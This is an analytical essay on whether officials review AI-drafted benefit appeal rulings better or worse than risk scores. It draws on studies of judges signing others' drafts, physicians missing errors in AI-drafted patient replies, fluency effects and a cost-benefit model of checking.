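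The third experiment is the best direct support for the view that a draft is harder to review, but the other two complicate it. If a pause works about as well as writing, the benefit may come from time to think, and an agency could keep its drafts and require officials to wait before signing. The first experiment also tested writing before deciding. An official with a score often decides first and writes afterwards, so she may gain less than Liu's judges did unless she is willing to reconsider her decision when her reasons turn out to be inconsistent.

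A court in Shenzhen, China, separates the decision from the writing in another way. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a process in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning. The model can't anchor the judge to an outcome of its own because the judge decides first. Liu and Li argue that the process may instead reinforce what the judge already believed, though their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

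Liu gave a reason for the worry in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), saying it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". A judge who can't make the reasons for a decision work learns something about the case. If he is right, she loses that warning when a model drafts the reasons, because it can readily write them for either outcome. Zheng (2026) reports that Shenzhen's judges each handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system. The figures don't show how much of the model's reasoning the judges revised.

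Writing doesn't improve every decision, though. After reviewing the psychological research, Oldfather sorts decisions into three groups. Some are so easy that writing makes no difference. Others, such as the analysis of a complicated statute, usually benefit from writing. Writing can worsen the third group, decisions that depend on a complex set of facts and on impressions the judge can't easily express. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing, in which the effort to justify a judgement in words displaces what the person had correctly sensed. Oldfather warns against generalizing too far from laboratory tasks that are unlike judging.

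A benefit appeal can raise all three kinds of question. It may be obvious whether the worker filed on time. Whether a change of shift counts as good cause is a legal question, and whether she was telling the truth about her health depends partly on impressions from the hearing. The view that a draft is harder to review than a score is strongest on the legal question, where an official loses the most by receiving the reasons instead of writing them. Even there, Oldfather leaves open whether careful editing disciplines thought as writing does, though he suspects it does not.

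### Why a draft might be easier to review

The view that a draft is easier to review than a score has no advocate as explicit as Martin. No full published defence of it for AI-drafted decisions is known, so the case for it has to rest on general arguments about written reasons and on the weaknesses of scores.

The main argument is that evidence can contradict a statement in a draft but not a score. If the draft states that the worker gave no medical reason for leaving, the doctor's letter contradicts it, and the official can strike the sentence out. The same letter can't show that a score of 80 percent was wrong, because that score already allows for some workers being eligible. The official can still decide that the letter matters more than the score, but she can't tell from the score whether the model's input included the letter.

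A draft also breaks the review into smaller questions of fact and law, each of which the official can answer. With a score, she has to judge eligibility as a whole, with no indication of where the model might have gone wrong.

Training also makes drafts easier to review than scores. Appeals referees and judges read rulings throughout their careers, and many have seen higher courts overturn rulings, so they know what a weak one looks like. Few have comparable training in probabilities, and an official may not know which group of past claims the 80 percent refers to or how far to adjust it for an unusual fact.

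Appeal courts rely on much the same reasoning. Oldfather observes that a trial court's opinion gives the appeal court "something to review", whereas a decision without reasons is harder to assess on its merits. He adds that readers can learn more from a run of opinions than from one. If a court keeps giving the same reason for outcomes that don't fit it, readers can question whether the reason is genuine. An agency could compare its drafts in the same way and might find, for instance, that the model treats night-shift cases inconsistently.

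Even the research on writing can support the view that a draft is easier to review than a score. Oldfather raises the possibility that a writer who has committed to one line of analysis becomes blind to the alternatives. An official reviewing a draft has not made that commitment, so she may find it easier to criticize the draft's argument than to abandon one of her own. She can also use the time she saves by not writing to study the file.

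These arguments show that a draft gives an official more to check, but not that she will check it. In an appeal, the losing side's lawyer has read the opinion closely and tells the court where the mistakes are, but the official has no such help.

An official can also confirm every sentence in a draft and still miss what is wrong with the draft as a whole. Dominguez Braswell (2026) makes this point in *Invisible Judgments*, from her experience as a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. A ruling depends on many small choices, such as which filing to read first and which facts deserve attention. When a judge asks current AI systems to analyse an issue, the systems compress these choices into seconds and present a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than hallucinations, the invented facts and citations that dominate discussion of legal AI.

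Dominguez Braswell thinks better design could reverse the problem. A system could record a judge's first inclination and show it again at the end, or flag facts the judge seems to be assuming and prompt the judge to check whether the record supports them. She doubts that vendors will build such checkpoints unprompted, since they slow the work down. Hopkins proposes a simpler measure, citing the source of each key statement in a draft. Both ideas support the view that drafts are easier to review than scores if someone designs them for review.

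### Judges who sign other people's drafts

Judges were signing text they had not written long before language models could produce it. Oldfather notes that the number of cases starting in the US federal courts of appeals each year rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 60,661 in 2003, and that most judges came to edit opinions their law clerks had drafted. The courts kept working, which is consistent with the view that a draft is easier to review than a score, but those who think a draft is harder to review question whether the judges kept thinking as hard.

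Dutch research is closer to benefit appeals because it concerns administrative courts, which hear disputes between citizens and public bodies. *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?* (Holvast and Mascini, 2020) reports a survey of 80 Dutch administrative judges and an experiment. The judges said that assistants who prepared memos and drafted judgments influenced the outcome of cases, and the experiment also found this influence. But an assistant may persuade a judge of the right answer, and the finding doesn't show how many bad drafts the judges caught.

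*Explaining Judicial Assistants' Influence on Adjudication* (Mascini and Holvast, 2020) examines what determines the size of that influence. It was related to how far judges saw a risk that assistants would not act as the judge wanted, but not to time pressure or the complexity of cases. The lack of correlation with time pressure and complexity is evidence against the view that overloaded reviewers rely most heavily on drafts, though only modest evidence because it comes from a survey. The link with perceived risk suggests that judges adjust their scrutiny to the person who wrote the draft.

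Judges also sign drafts written by one of the parties. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the practice in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), a sex discrimination case about the hiring of a recreation director. The trial judge announced in a memorandum that the woman who had applied should win. He then asked her side to propose detailed findings, let the city object to them, and issued findings that differed considerably from the proposal. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings he issued were his own conclusions.

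The rule also covers judges who take much less care. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even findings a trial court adopts verbatim from a party count as the court's own. A higher court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous, not just because it would have weighed the evidence differently. A judge who signs the findings without reading them therefore gets much the same protection on appeal as one who has worked through every line.

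*The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, by Steiker, Marcus and Posel, measures how much of such drafts courts keep in Harris County, Texas. It examines cases in which prisoners on death row challenged their convictions or sentences, often with evidence that the trial jury never heard. The trial court must make written findings, and both sides submit proposed versions. The study covers 191 contested sets of findings since 1995 in which prosecutors had proposed denying relief.

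| What happened to the prosecutors' drafts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual findings adopted verbatim | 20,261 of 21,275 | 95% |
| Sets adopted in full | 183 of 191 | 96% |
| Sets signed with even the heading unchanged | 167 of 191 | 87% |
| Sets in which the judge recommended relief | 6 of 191 | 3% |

If prosecutors' drafts were AI drafts, the override rate would be 3 percent and the edit rate about 13 percent, with most of the edits cosmetic. Almost all of the roughly 1,000 findings that judges did not adopt verbatim came from eight sets. Judges generally either signed the whole document or changed a substantial part of it, and seldom corrected only a few lines.

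Some details suggest that Texas judges had not read what they signed. Typing errors remained in the final orders. One judge signed 38 findings with the note "I think I've previously signed this", and another adopted a set six days before the prosecutors filed it. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) describes similar haste in Alabama, where courts adopted an 89-page order from the state's lawyers after one business day, with the word "proposed" still in its title.

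The Texas case also supports Hopkins's concern about later readers. The state's highest criminal court routinely adopts the trial court's findings, and federal courts then defer to them. So a prosecutor's wording can become the official account of a case without any judge having checked it against the evidence.

Harris County doesn't prove that drafts make reviewers more likely to sign, because the judges could have had a draft from each side, and signing the prisoner's would have taken no more effort than signing the state's. The wish to avoid writing can explain why the judges wrote so little themselves, but not why they nearly always chose the same side. Steiker and colleagues point to scarce resources, the way Texas selects its judges, the lack of consequences for rubber-stamping, and the review of convictions by the same court that imposed them. A supporter of the carry-over view would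 call all of these features of the workplace.

The state may also have been right in many of these cases. The study gives examples of adopted findings that the record plainly contradicts, but it doesn't show how many of the 191 recommendations were wrong, so nobody can calculate a correction rate from it.

Neither kind of human draft closely resembles a model's. A judge can ask a clerk why a case is missing from the memo, and the clerk has a reputation to protect. A good clerk will also tell the judge when the intended result can't be justified in a written opinion. A model can answer questions about its draft, but it has no career at stake, and its answers may not describe how it produced the text.

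Officials might trust an AI draft more than a party's draft, which everyone knows was written to win and which an opponent is there to challenge. But the Texas judges knew who had written their drafts and signed them anyway, so knowing about a bias is evidently not enough to make people look for it. In *Anderson*, a judge handled the same kind of document far better, after deciding the case first and hearing objections. An agency could copy both steps by having officials note a provisional view before they open the draft and letting claimants comment before anyone signs. None of this precedent includes officials who received a score instead, so it can't show whether people review either kind of draft better or worse than they would a score.

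### Where the three views make different predictions

The disagreement depends largely on three factual points. The first is fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads, whether or not it is correct. The second is how much effort it takes to rewrite a draft compared with signing it. The third is working conditions, such as caseload and training. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, a law journal's commentary on Nevada's plan, reports a concern about working conditions, that staff might feel pressure to approve drafts hastily.

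| | Staff treat drafts as they treat scores | Drafts are harder to review | Drafts are easier to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Polished writing makes little difference to how many wrong outcomes staff correct. | Staff correct fewer wrong outcomes when the writing is smoother. | Clear writing helps staff find the claims they need to check. |
| Effort | Overrides depend mainly on trust, blame and the rules, so easier rewriting changes little. | Staff sign drafts they doubt when rewriting would take long, and override more if rewriting becomes easy. | Staff spend the time they save on writing in the file, and correct more errors. |
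| Working conditions | Caseload, training and rules explain most differences between offices, whichever tool they use. | Drafts get worse review even in a well-run office, and pressure widens the gap. | Drafts get better review if staff have time to open the file, and lose the advantage if they don't. |

The table compares drafts with scores, so evidence about drafts alone will often fit more than one column. For example, if officials in some agency sign most of their bad drafts, that fits the view that drafts are harder to review, but it also fits the carry-over view if the same officials were just as careless with scores.

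## Whether fluent writing hides errors

Unlike a risk score, a language model's draft ruling reads as though a careful official wrote it. People who think drafts are harder to review than scores expect this fluent writing to make officials less watchful, even when the errors are just as easy to check against the file.

When people write decisions, their style gives some indication of how careful they were. A referee who understands the rule on good cause usually explains it clearly, while one who is unsure often writes a muddled paragraph, so a supervisor can find weak points by looking for muddled writing. Length and tone are also rough guides, because a detailed ruling in correct legal language takes time and training to write. This connection fails when a language model writes the draft, because the model can misread the doctor's letter and still describe it as smoothly as the filing date.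 The official then has no awkward paragraph to prompt a second look.

Studies of replies to patients suggest that a model can do better on style than on substance. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues found that 16 primary care physicians rated AI replies above those of health care professionals for communication style and empathy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison by Kaur and colleagues in which replies from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, beat doctors' replies on empathy and readability but not on accuracy. Small and colleagues, by contrast, found the AI replies longer, more complex and harder to read. AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one", said Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who helped analyse 146,000 conversations between patients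 and doctors, in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages in a simulation, with AI-drafted replies they could edit before sending.

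Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts that contained errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

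| Result | Physicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed the error, for each of the four drafts | 13 or more |
| Sent the wrong draft with no edits, for each of the four | 7 to 9 |
| Corrected all four errors | 1 |
| Found the drafts helpful | 19 |
| Found the drafts trustworthy | 18 |
| Thought the drafts safe to use | 15 |
| Thought the drafts accurate | 14 |

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts. Only five of the 20 flagged the problem in the reply about the child. Nineteen sent at least one wrong reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

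Many of the physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. At least 13 physicians missed each error but at most nine sent that draft unchanged, so at least four changed the wording of each wrong draft and left the error in. The edit rate on the wrong drafts was 55 to 65 percent, while the correction rate was about a third. An agency that judged attention by counting edits would have thought these reviewers fairly attentive.

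It is less clear that fluency was to blame. The physicians saw no clumsy drafts, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more errors in those. Most of them missed the misspelled medicine, which doesn't fit the theory well, because a reader who judges by smoothness should notice a misspelling. Haste would explain the miss at least as well, though one drug name can look much like another. The judges in Harris County signed orders that still contained typing errors, so rough text also gets through review.

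Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, an explanation unrelated to style. Fourteen of the 18 drafts (78 percent) had no significant errors. Nevada's referees would see even fewer wrong drafts if the state's tool meets its 90 percent threshold, but a risk score that was right as often might make them just as complacent.

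The experiment had no group that answered the messages without drafts. Some physicians may not have known the current vaccination guidance and would have given the old advice unaided, so over-reliance may not explain every missed error. The sample was also small, and doctors could judge the short medical messages largely from their own knowledge. An official has to compare a ruling with a file and a statute, which takes longer but gives her something definite to check against. The result is good evidence that qualified people approve wrong drafts, but only weak evidence about whether they would have done better with a risk score.

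### Longer answers and surer readers

To isolate the effect of writing, a study has to change the words while keeping the answer the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Each model answered multiple-choice or trivia questions and explained its answers. In the main experiment on wording, 179 people read the explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

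The explanations came in nine versions, combining three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two. In an earlier experiment, the models' internal estimates of their accuracy scored around 0.75 or higher on the same measure.

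The barest version is quite close to a risk category, since it states an outcome and roughly how likely it is to be correct. On that reading, the experiment compares something like a score with something like a draft, and the prose increased trust without helping participants find errors. However, longer explanations contain more claims as well as more words, so the result is more about length and content than fluency. The participants were also members of the public, and most of them could not answer the questions. When they departed from the model's answer in the multiple-choice tests, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. An official with the case file is better placed than they were to find errors.

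People also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal estimate, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the formats differ in a way that has little to do with writing quality, since a score of 80 percent expresses uncertainty, whereas a ruling normally states its conclusion without qualification. A draft dismissing the warehouse worker's appeal could read the same whether the model's internal estimate was 55 percent or 95 percent.

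An agency could print that estimate beside the draft, so that officials see a score and a draft together. The experiment suggests that this would make officials more doubtful in roughly the right cases. It might not lead them to the right outcome, because the matched wording did not improve participants' own answers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), however, people checking factual claims were less confident when given a model's explanations than when given retrieved source passages, though they were overconfident in their wrong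 judgements. Readers may gain confidence from anything that looks like support, and a quotation from a statute could reassure an official more than the model's own argument.

### How a draft shapes the edited text

Even reviewers who read a draft closely can keep its content instead of what they would have written themselves. Early evidence comes from *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), which studied six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital in 2023. The oncologists first answered invented messages from cancer patients in their own words, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they considered them fit to send.

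Editing shortened GPT-4's drafts only slightly, from an average of 169 words to 160, while the replies the same oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34. GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to tell a patient to come in and more likely to offer education and advice on self-care. The edited drafts resembled GPT-4's originals far more than the doctors' own replies in their mix of topics.

Agreement between doctors also changed, rising from 0.10 for the handwritten replies to 0.52 for the edited ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Greater agreement among officials would be poor evidence of better review, because officials who all start from the same model's drafts will agree more whether the drafts are right or wrong. An agency might still welcome it in appeal rulings, since claimants with similar cases should get similar answers.

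On a more favourable reading, busy doctors may have kept the longer text because it contained explanations they would have liked to write themselves. Chen and her co-authors did praise the quality of the extra material. The oncologists judged 82.1 percent of the drafts safe and 58.3 percent fit to send without editing, according to Medical Xpress' *Research identifies pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*. In 7.1 percent of their assessments, they also thought the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, usually because it was wrong about how urgent the case was.

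Chen and colleagues suspect both automation bias and anchoring, and two features of the design favour anchoring as an explanation. First, the doctors did not know whether a person or a model had written the drafts. In 31 percent of cases they thought a human had written GPT-4's draft, so trust in computers can't explain those cases. Second, they had answered 26 cases by hand before editing drafts for 26, apparently the same ones, yet their edited replies did not stay close to what they had first written. This is discouraging for the idea that officials should note a provisional view before opening a draft. However, the doctors were instructed to make each draft acceptable, and they may have accepted replies that differed from what they would have written themselves.

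Later work has found similar effects on wording. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines beginners editing audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. For a scene from the film *Tangled*, one editor added a missing action but kept the draft's "the woman" for Rapunzel. Most editors kept some of the subtle errors, especially about where things were. The study attributes this partly to how noticeable an error is and how easily an editor can verify it. Both factors would apply to clumsy drafts as much as to fluent ones.

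*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the text itself. Academic authors edited human-written and AI-written abstracts for scientific papers. They made substantially fewer changes to the AI abstracts, mainly because of properties of the text, such as readability, rather than their beliefs about AI. Participants who used AI frequently or trusted it highly treated its abstracts no differently than other participants did.

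This is some evidence against the view that reviewers will treat drafts as they treat scores. If attitudes to machines governed how people edit, an official's trust in scores might predict how she handles drafts. But readability seems to matter separately, and a numerical score has no comparable quality. However, a readable abstract may need less editing, and the experiment counted changes without showing that authors left more errors in the more readable abstracts.

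### Clumsy wording and wrong meaning

Translation researchers have long judged machine translations separately on fluency and on adequacy, meaning how well they preserve the sense of the original. These two qualities are the hardest to separate in a draft ruling. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, is an early test of how each affects users' trust. Users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning, although wrong meaning is the more serious fault.

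Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, followed this up with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four Spanish sentences, one at a time, with English translations. They rated each translation and chose which of two pictures the Spanish described. Some translations had awkward but harmless phrases, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others were grammatical but wrong. In one, a sentence about stepping on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to the wrong picture.

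| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| None | 63 | No | No |

The middle group fits the theory about fluency best. These visitors knew enough to sense a problem in an awkward translation, but didn't notice when a smooth one had the wrong meaning. Similarly, an official who has only skimmed the file may query a garbled sentence about the worker's shifts but accept a well-written one that is false.

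The idea that fluent writing hides errors fits visitors with no Spanish less well. They failed to notice even the clumsy English, which English speakers had noticed when the researchers checked the material beforehand. Xiao and colleagues found that people without the language often relied on a translation because they had no way of assessing it, even when they did not assume it was right. Their problem was having nothing but the smoothness of the writing to go on, more than being deceived by it. An official who gets a score without an explanation is in roughly the same position.

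The visitors who knew Spanish well detected every kind of error, so good wording does not hide a wrong meaning from a reader who can easily compare it with the source. But there were only 36 of these visitors, and each checked only four short sentences, with the original beside each one. Checking a two-page draft against a five-hour hearing is much harder. Neither study tested professional post-editors, who correct machine translations and whose work is closer to an official's.

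### Reviewers who kept their own view

Clinicians in real practices have been far less passive than the simulations suggest. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* describes a trial in which 27 providers used only 17.5 percent of the 7,605 replies GPT-4 drafted for them. Use rose to 35.8 percent after nurses joined. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds low use across live pilots and a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending.

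These figures count against the idea that fluent writing persuades every reader. They don't show how often clinicians corrected errors, because clinicians could have discarded sound drafts and sent faulty ones. Ignoring a draft is also less work for a doctor, who can type 34 words of her own, than for a referee, who has to write a whole ruling.

Doctors also resist anchoring under some conditions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before some of the consultations, a chatbot interviewed the patient and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for about 15 seconds, then saw the patient and wrote their own notes.

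The researchers looked for signs that specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to tell apart notes by specialists who had read a full report and notes by those whose report gave only the patient's age and sex, and it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The trial had real patients and far more doctors than Chen's experiment, so its results deserve considerable weight in judging whether reading AI prose changes what experts do.

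The study by Tao and colleagues bears less directly on drafts that an official signs, because the specialists wrote their own notes and the chatbot's wording never became the default text. They also met the patient between reading the report and writing, so they had another source of information, as hotline workers in Allegheny County had the caller and the original records. Tao and colleagues did not insert wrong reports to see who would catch them, and a comparison of all the notes could miss influence in a few cases. A Nevada referee has met the claimant, as these specialists had met the patient, but has finished text to edit, as Chen's oncologists did.

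Reviewers have sometimes caught most of the errors in a draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical records, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. These drafts were transcriptions, not text composed by a language model, and a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, which is the kind of error the theory predicts people will notice. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, whether or not the prose is fluent.

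Fluent output can have too little influence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. If polished answers persuaded experts, the physicians with access should have scored much closer to GPT-4.

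### Prose against a bare label

Most of this research can show that errors in fluent text get through, but not that more get through than with a score, because the reviewers never saw a score. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, come closest to making that comparison. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images with the help of an AI system that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time.

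For 20 of the images, participants saw only the suggested label. For the others, they also saw a short written explanation, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, or both. They then decided whether the finding was present. The researchers doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers to discourage careless answers.

Across all the images, the format did not significantly affect accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse with text alone than with a heat map (6.2 percent) or with both (7.3 percent). When the suggestion was wrong but the accompanying text was comparatively accurate, people were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation, which was the clearest difference from the bare label.

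That last combination is a realistic danger in a benefit appeal. A draft could give the right dates, describe the change of shift correctly and quote the current rule, then reach the wrong conclusion about good cause. An official who checks the facts and finds them accurate has some reason to trust the rest, whereas a bare score contains no accurate details to reassure her.

Participants also ranked the written explanations above the other formats. On average, they thought the system with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. They spent 42.8 seconds on an image when they had a written explanation, compared with 36.0 seconds when they had only the label, so they do not seem to have skipped the reading.

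Staff can agree with a tool more often and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool with two possible outcomes is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. With a bare label, staff override 40 wrong outputs and 50 right ones, leaving 110 final errors. With prose, they trust the tool more and override 30 wrong outputs and 25 right ones, leaving 95. Total errors fall, but ten more people receive a wrong decision that the tool proposed and an official failed to stop. These numbers are invented, but a similar trade-off could explain why an average over all cases shows no effect even though prose makes wrong advice more persuasive.

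Kayser and colleagues compared decisions made with and without explanatory text. They didn't vary how fluent the text was, and their explanations were far shorter than a ruling, so even this experiment doesn't establish that fluency caused the extra agreement. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also found more over-reliance with written explanations than with highlighted ones, but they attribute this to the text being harder to understand. If they are right, clearer writing would help officials find errors, as expected by people who think drafts are easier to review.

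Sánchez also describes a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Those readers saw a suggested category without persuasive prose, so an agency that returned to bare scores to avoid the effects of good writing would still risk reviewers accepting wrong outputs.

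## Whether the effort of rewriting leads staff to accept drafts

An official who overrides a risk score does little extra work, because she has to write the decision letter anyway, and a letter allowing the warehouse worker's appeal takes about as long to write as one dismissing it. When an AI tool has drafted the decision, an official who rejects its outcome has to discard a finished letter and write another.

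This asymmetry would exist even if the draft were badly written, so it is a separate reason from fluency to expect officials to review drafts less well than they review scores. It could lower the correction rate because an official might sign a draft she doubts if replacing it would take the rest of the afternoon. She might also avoid looking for errors, since finding one would make more work for her.

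### When a check pays the reviewer

Vasconcelos et al. argue that accepting an AI system's wrong answers is often a choice and not a fixed habit of mind. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking, and what they would gain by being right, against the ease of going along with the system. They set this out in words, but a simple inequality expresses the same idea for a reviewer, with every cost in minutes. A check pays her when

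p × d × (L − r) > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the chance that a check finds the error. L is the time the reviewer loses to a missed error, for instance if the case comes back and she has to redo it. r is the extra time she needs to correct a found error, and c is the time the check itself takes. Finding an error saves her L but adds r, so the left-hand side is the time she can expect a check to save.

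Suppose the tool is wrong in one case in ten (p = 0.1) and a check finds six errors in ten (d = 0.6). A check takes 20 minutes, and a missed error takes up 400 minutes of the official's time. Overriding a score adds five minutes, while replacing a draft takes 180, which matches Nevada's early estimate for an average appeal handled without the tool. The other values are invented.

| | r | c | Expected saving, p × d × (L − r) | Does checking pay? |
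|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 20 | 23.7 | Yes |
| Draft | 180 | 20 | 13.2 | No |
| Draft the tool can redo on request | 10 | 20 | 23.4 | Yes |
| Draft with citations that halve checking time | 180 | 10 | 13.2 | Yes |

An official who followed this arithmetic strictly would check every score and no drafts. In 1,000 cases with 100 wrong outputs, she would correct 60 of the wrong scores and none of the wrong drafts, even though she is equally trusting and busy in both situations. Real officials behave less uniformly, but that doesn't change the direction of the effect. With the other values fixed, checking is no longer worthwhile once a correction takes more than about 67 minutes.

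The claimant's loss is not part of L. A worker wrongly refused benefits may go without income for weeks, while the official loses at most 400 minutes, and only if somebody notices the mistake. If checking each of the 1,000 drafts took 20 minutes and replacing each of the 60 bad ones took 180, the total would be 30,800 minutes, against 180,000 to write every ruling by hand. The agency could therefore have officials review drafts carefully and still save most of the time it hoped to save, but an official has no reason to take that care unless the agency gives her one.

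If she finds a definite error, she should still correct it, because rewriting takes 180 minutes and the error would lose her 400 minutes later. Suppose instead that she has read the file and remains unsure, that there are only two possible outcomes, and that a wrong decision loses her 400 minutes whether she accepts the tool's outcome or overrides it. Let q be the chance that the tool is wrong, L the time lost to a wrong decision, and r the extra time overriding takes. On average, accepting loses her q × L and overriding loses her (1 − q) × L + r, so overriding saves time only when q is greater than (L + r) ÷ 2L. With a score, she should override once she thinks it slightly more likely wrong than right, at 50.6 percent. With a draft, the threshold is 72.5 percent, so she would still sign a ruling she thought 70 percent likely to be wrong.

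### Where format matters in the model, and where it doesn't

The model also gives some support to the view that evidence about scores carries over to drafts. With these numbers, checking a score is worthwhile when the tool is wrong in more than 8.4 percent of cases, and checking a draft is worthwhile when it is wrong in more than 15.2 percent. Between those two rates, the official checks a score but not a draft. She checks both above 15.2 percent and neither below 8.4 percent, so in those ranges what an agency had seen with scores would be a fair guide to drafts. A tool that only just meets Nevada's required success rate of 90 percent is wrong in 10 percent of cases, which falls between the two rates.

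A more accurate tool can also lead to more wrong decisions. If 20 percent of drafts are wrong, checking them is worth the effort, and an official who catches six in ten errors leaves 80 wrong rulings in every 1,000. If the vendor halves the error rate to 10 percent, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she accepts every draft and leaves 100 wrong rulings. The same problem arises with risk scores, but at a lower error rate.

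Several of the assumptions are crude. Some errors in a draft, such as a wrong section number, take two minutes to fix, and only a wrong outcome is likely to need a new letter. If half the errors took five minutes to fix and half took 180, the expected saving would be 18.5 minutes, still slightly less than the 20 minutes spent checking. The model also assumes that checking takes 20 minutes in both formats. With a score, though, the official opens the file anyway to find facts for her letter, so checking probably adds less time. Allowing for that would widen the gap between the formats.

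Making corrections easy doesn't help if L is close to zero. This may help explain why judges in Harris County nearly always signed the prosecutor's findings, although signing the prisoner's would have been as easy. If a missed error is only as bad for a judge as losing 50 minutes, a check saves him 2.7 minutes at best, even when the correction takes five, so he won't spend 20 minutes checking.

The evidence for the cost-benefit account comes from five experiments by Vasconcelos et al., in which 731 people recruited online had to pick the true exit of a maze from four, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80 percent of the time. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system highlighted its proposed path than when it only named an exit. In the smaller mazes, highlighting made no clear difference, presumably because people could easily trace the route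 themselves. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. The 15 people shown a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong answers.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The experiments are decent evidence that c and L affect how carefully people check. The evidence on r is much weaker, because none of them separately varied the effort of correcting an answer. Participants who saw the suggested path go through a wall still had to find the right exit or guess, but entering a different answer took no longer than accepting the suggested one. Vasconcelos and her co-authors also list high-stakes and open-ended writing tasks among those they have not tested. Their reasoning therefore implies that a finished letter deters checking, but their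 experiments did not test this.

### Asking the tool for another draft

Redrafting on request would remove most of the asymmetry. The official would tell the tool that the doctor's letter gives the worker good cause, and the tool would write a ruling that allows the appeal. She would then have to read the new version, which could contain new errors. Even if that takes another 20 minutes, raising r from 10 to 30, checking the first draft still saves an expected 22.2 minutes.

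This feature should raise the correction rate a good deal if drafts are hard to review because rewriting them takes effort, but it should change little if trust and fear of blame matter more, as the carry-over view holds. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by switching the feature on for half its staff. No published test of this kind is known.

Wrong overrides also become easier, because the official no longer has to write reasons that might have changed her mind. In the model above, redrafting lowers the certainty she needs to override a draft from 72.5 percent to about 51 percent. This helps claimants if her doubts are usually right, but harms them if she mostly doubts correct drafts.

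Disagreeing can also create work that a quick redraft doesn't remove. In Nevada, the department plans to investigate each discrepancy between a referee and the tool, and any time the referee spends answering questions would count towards r.
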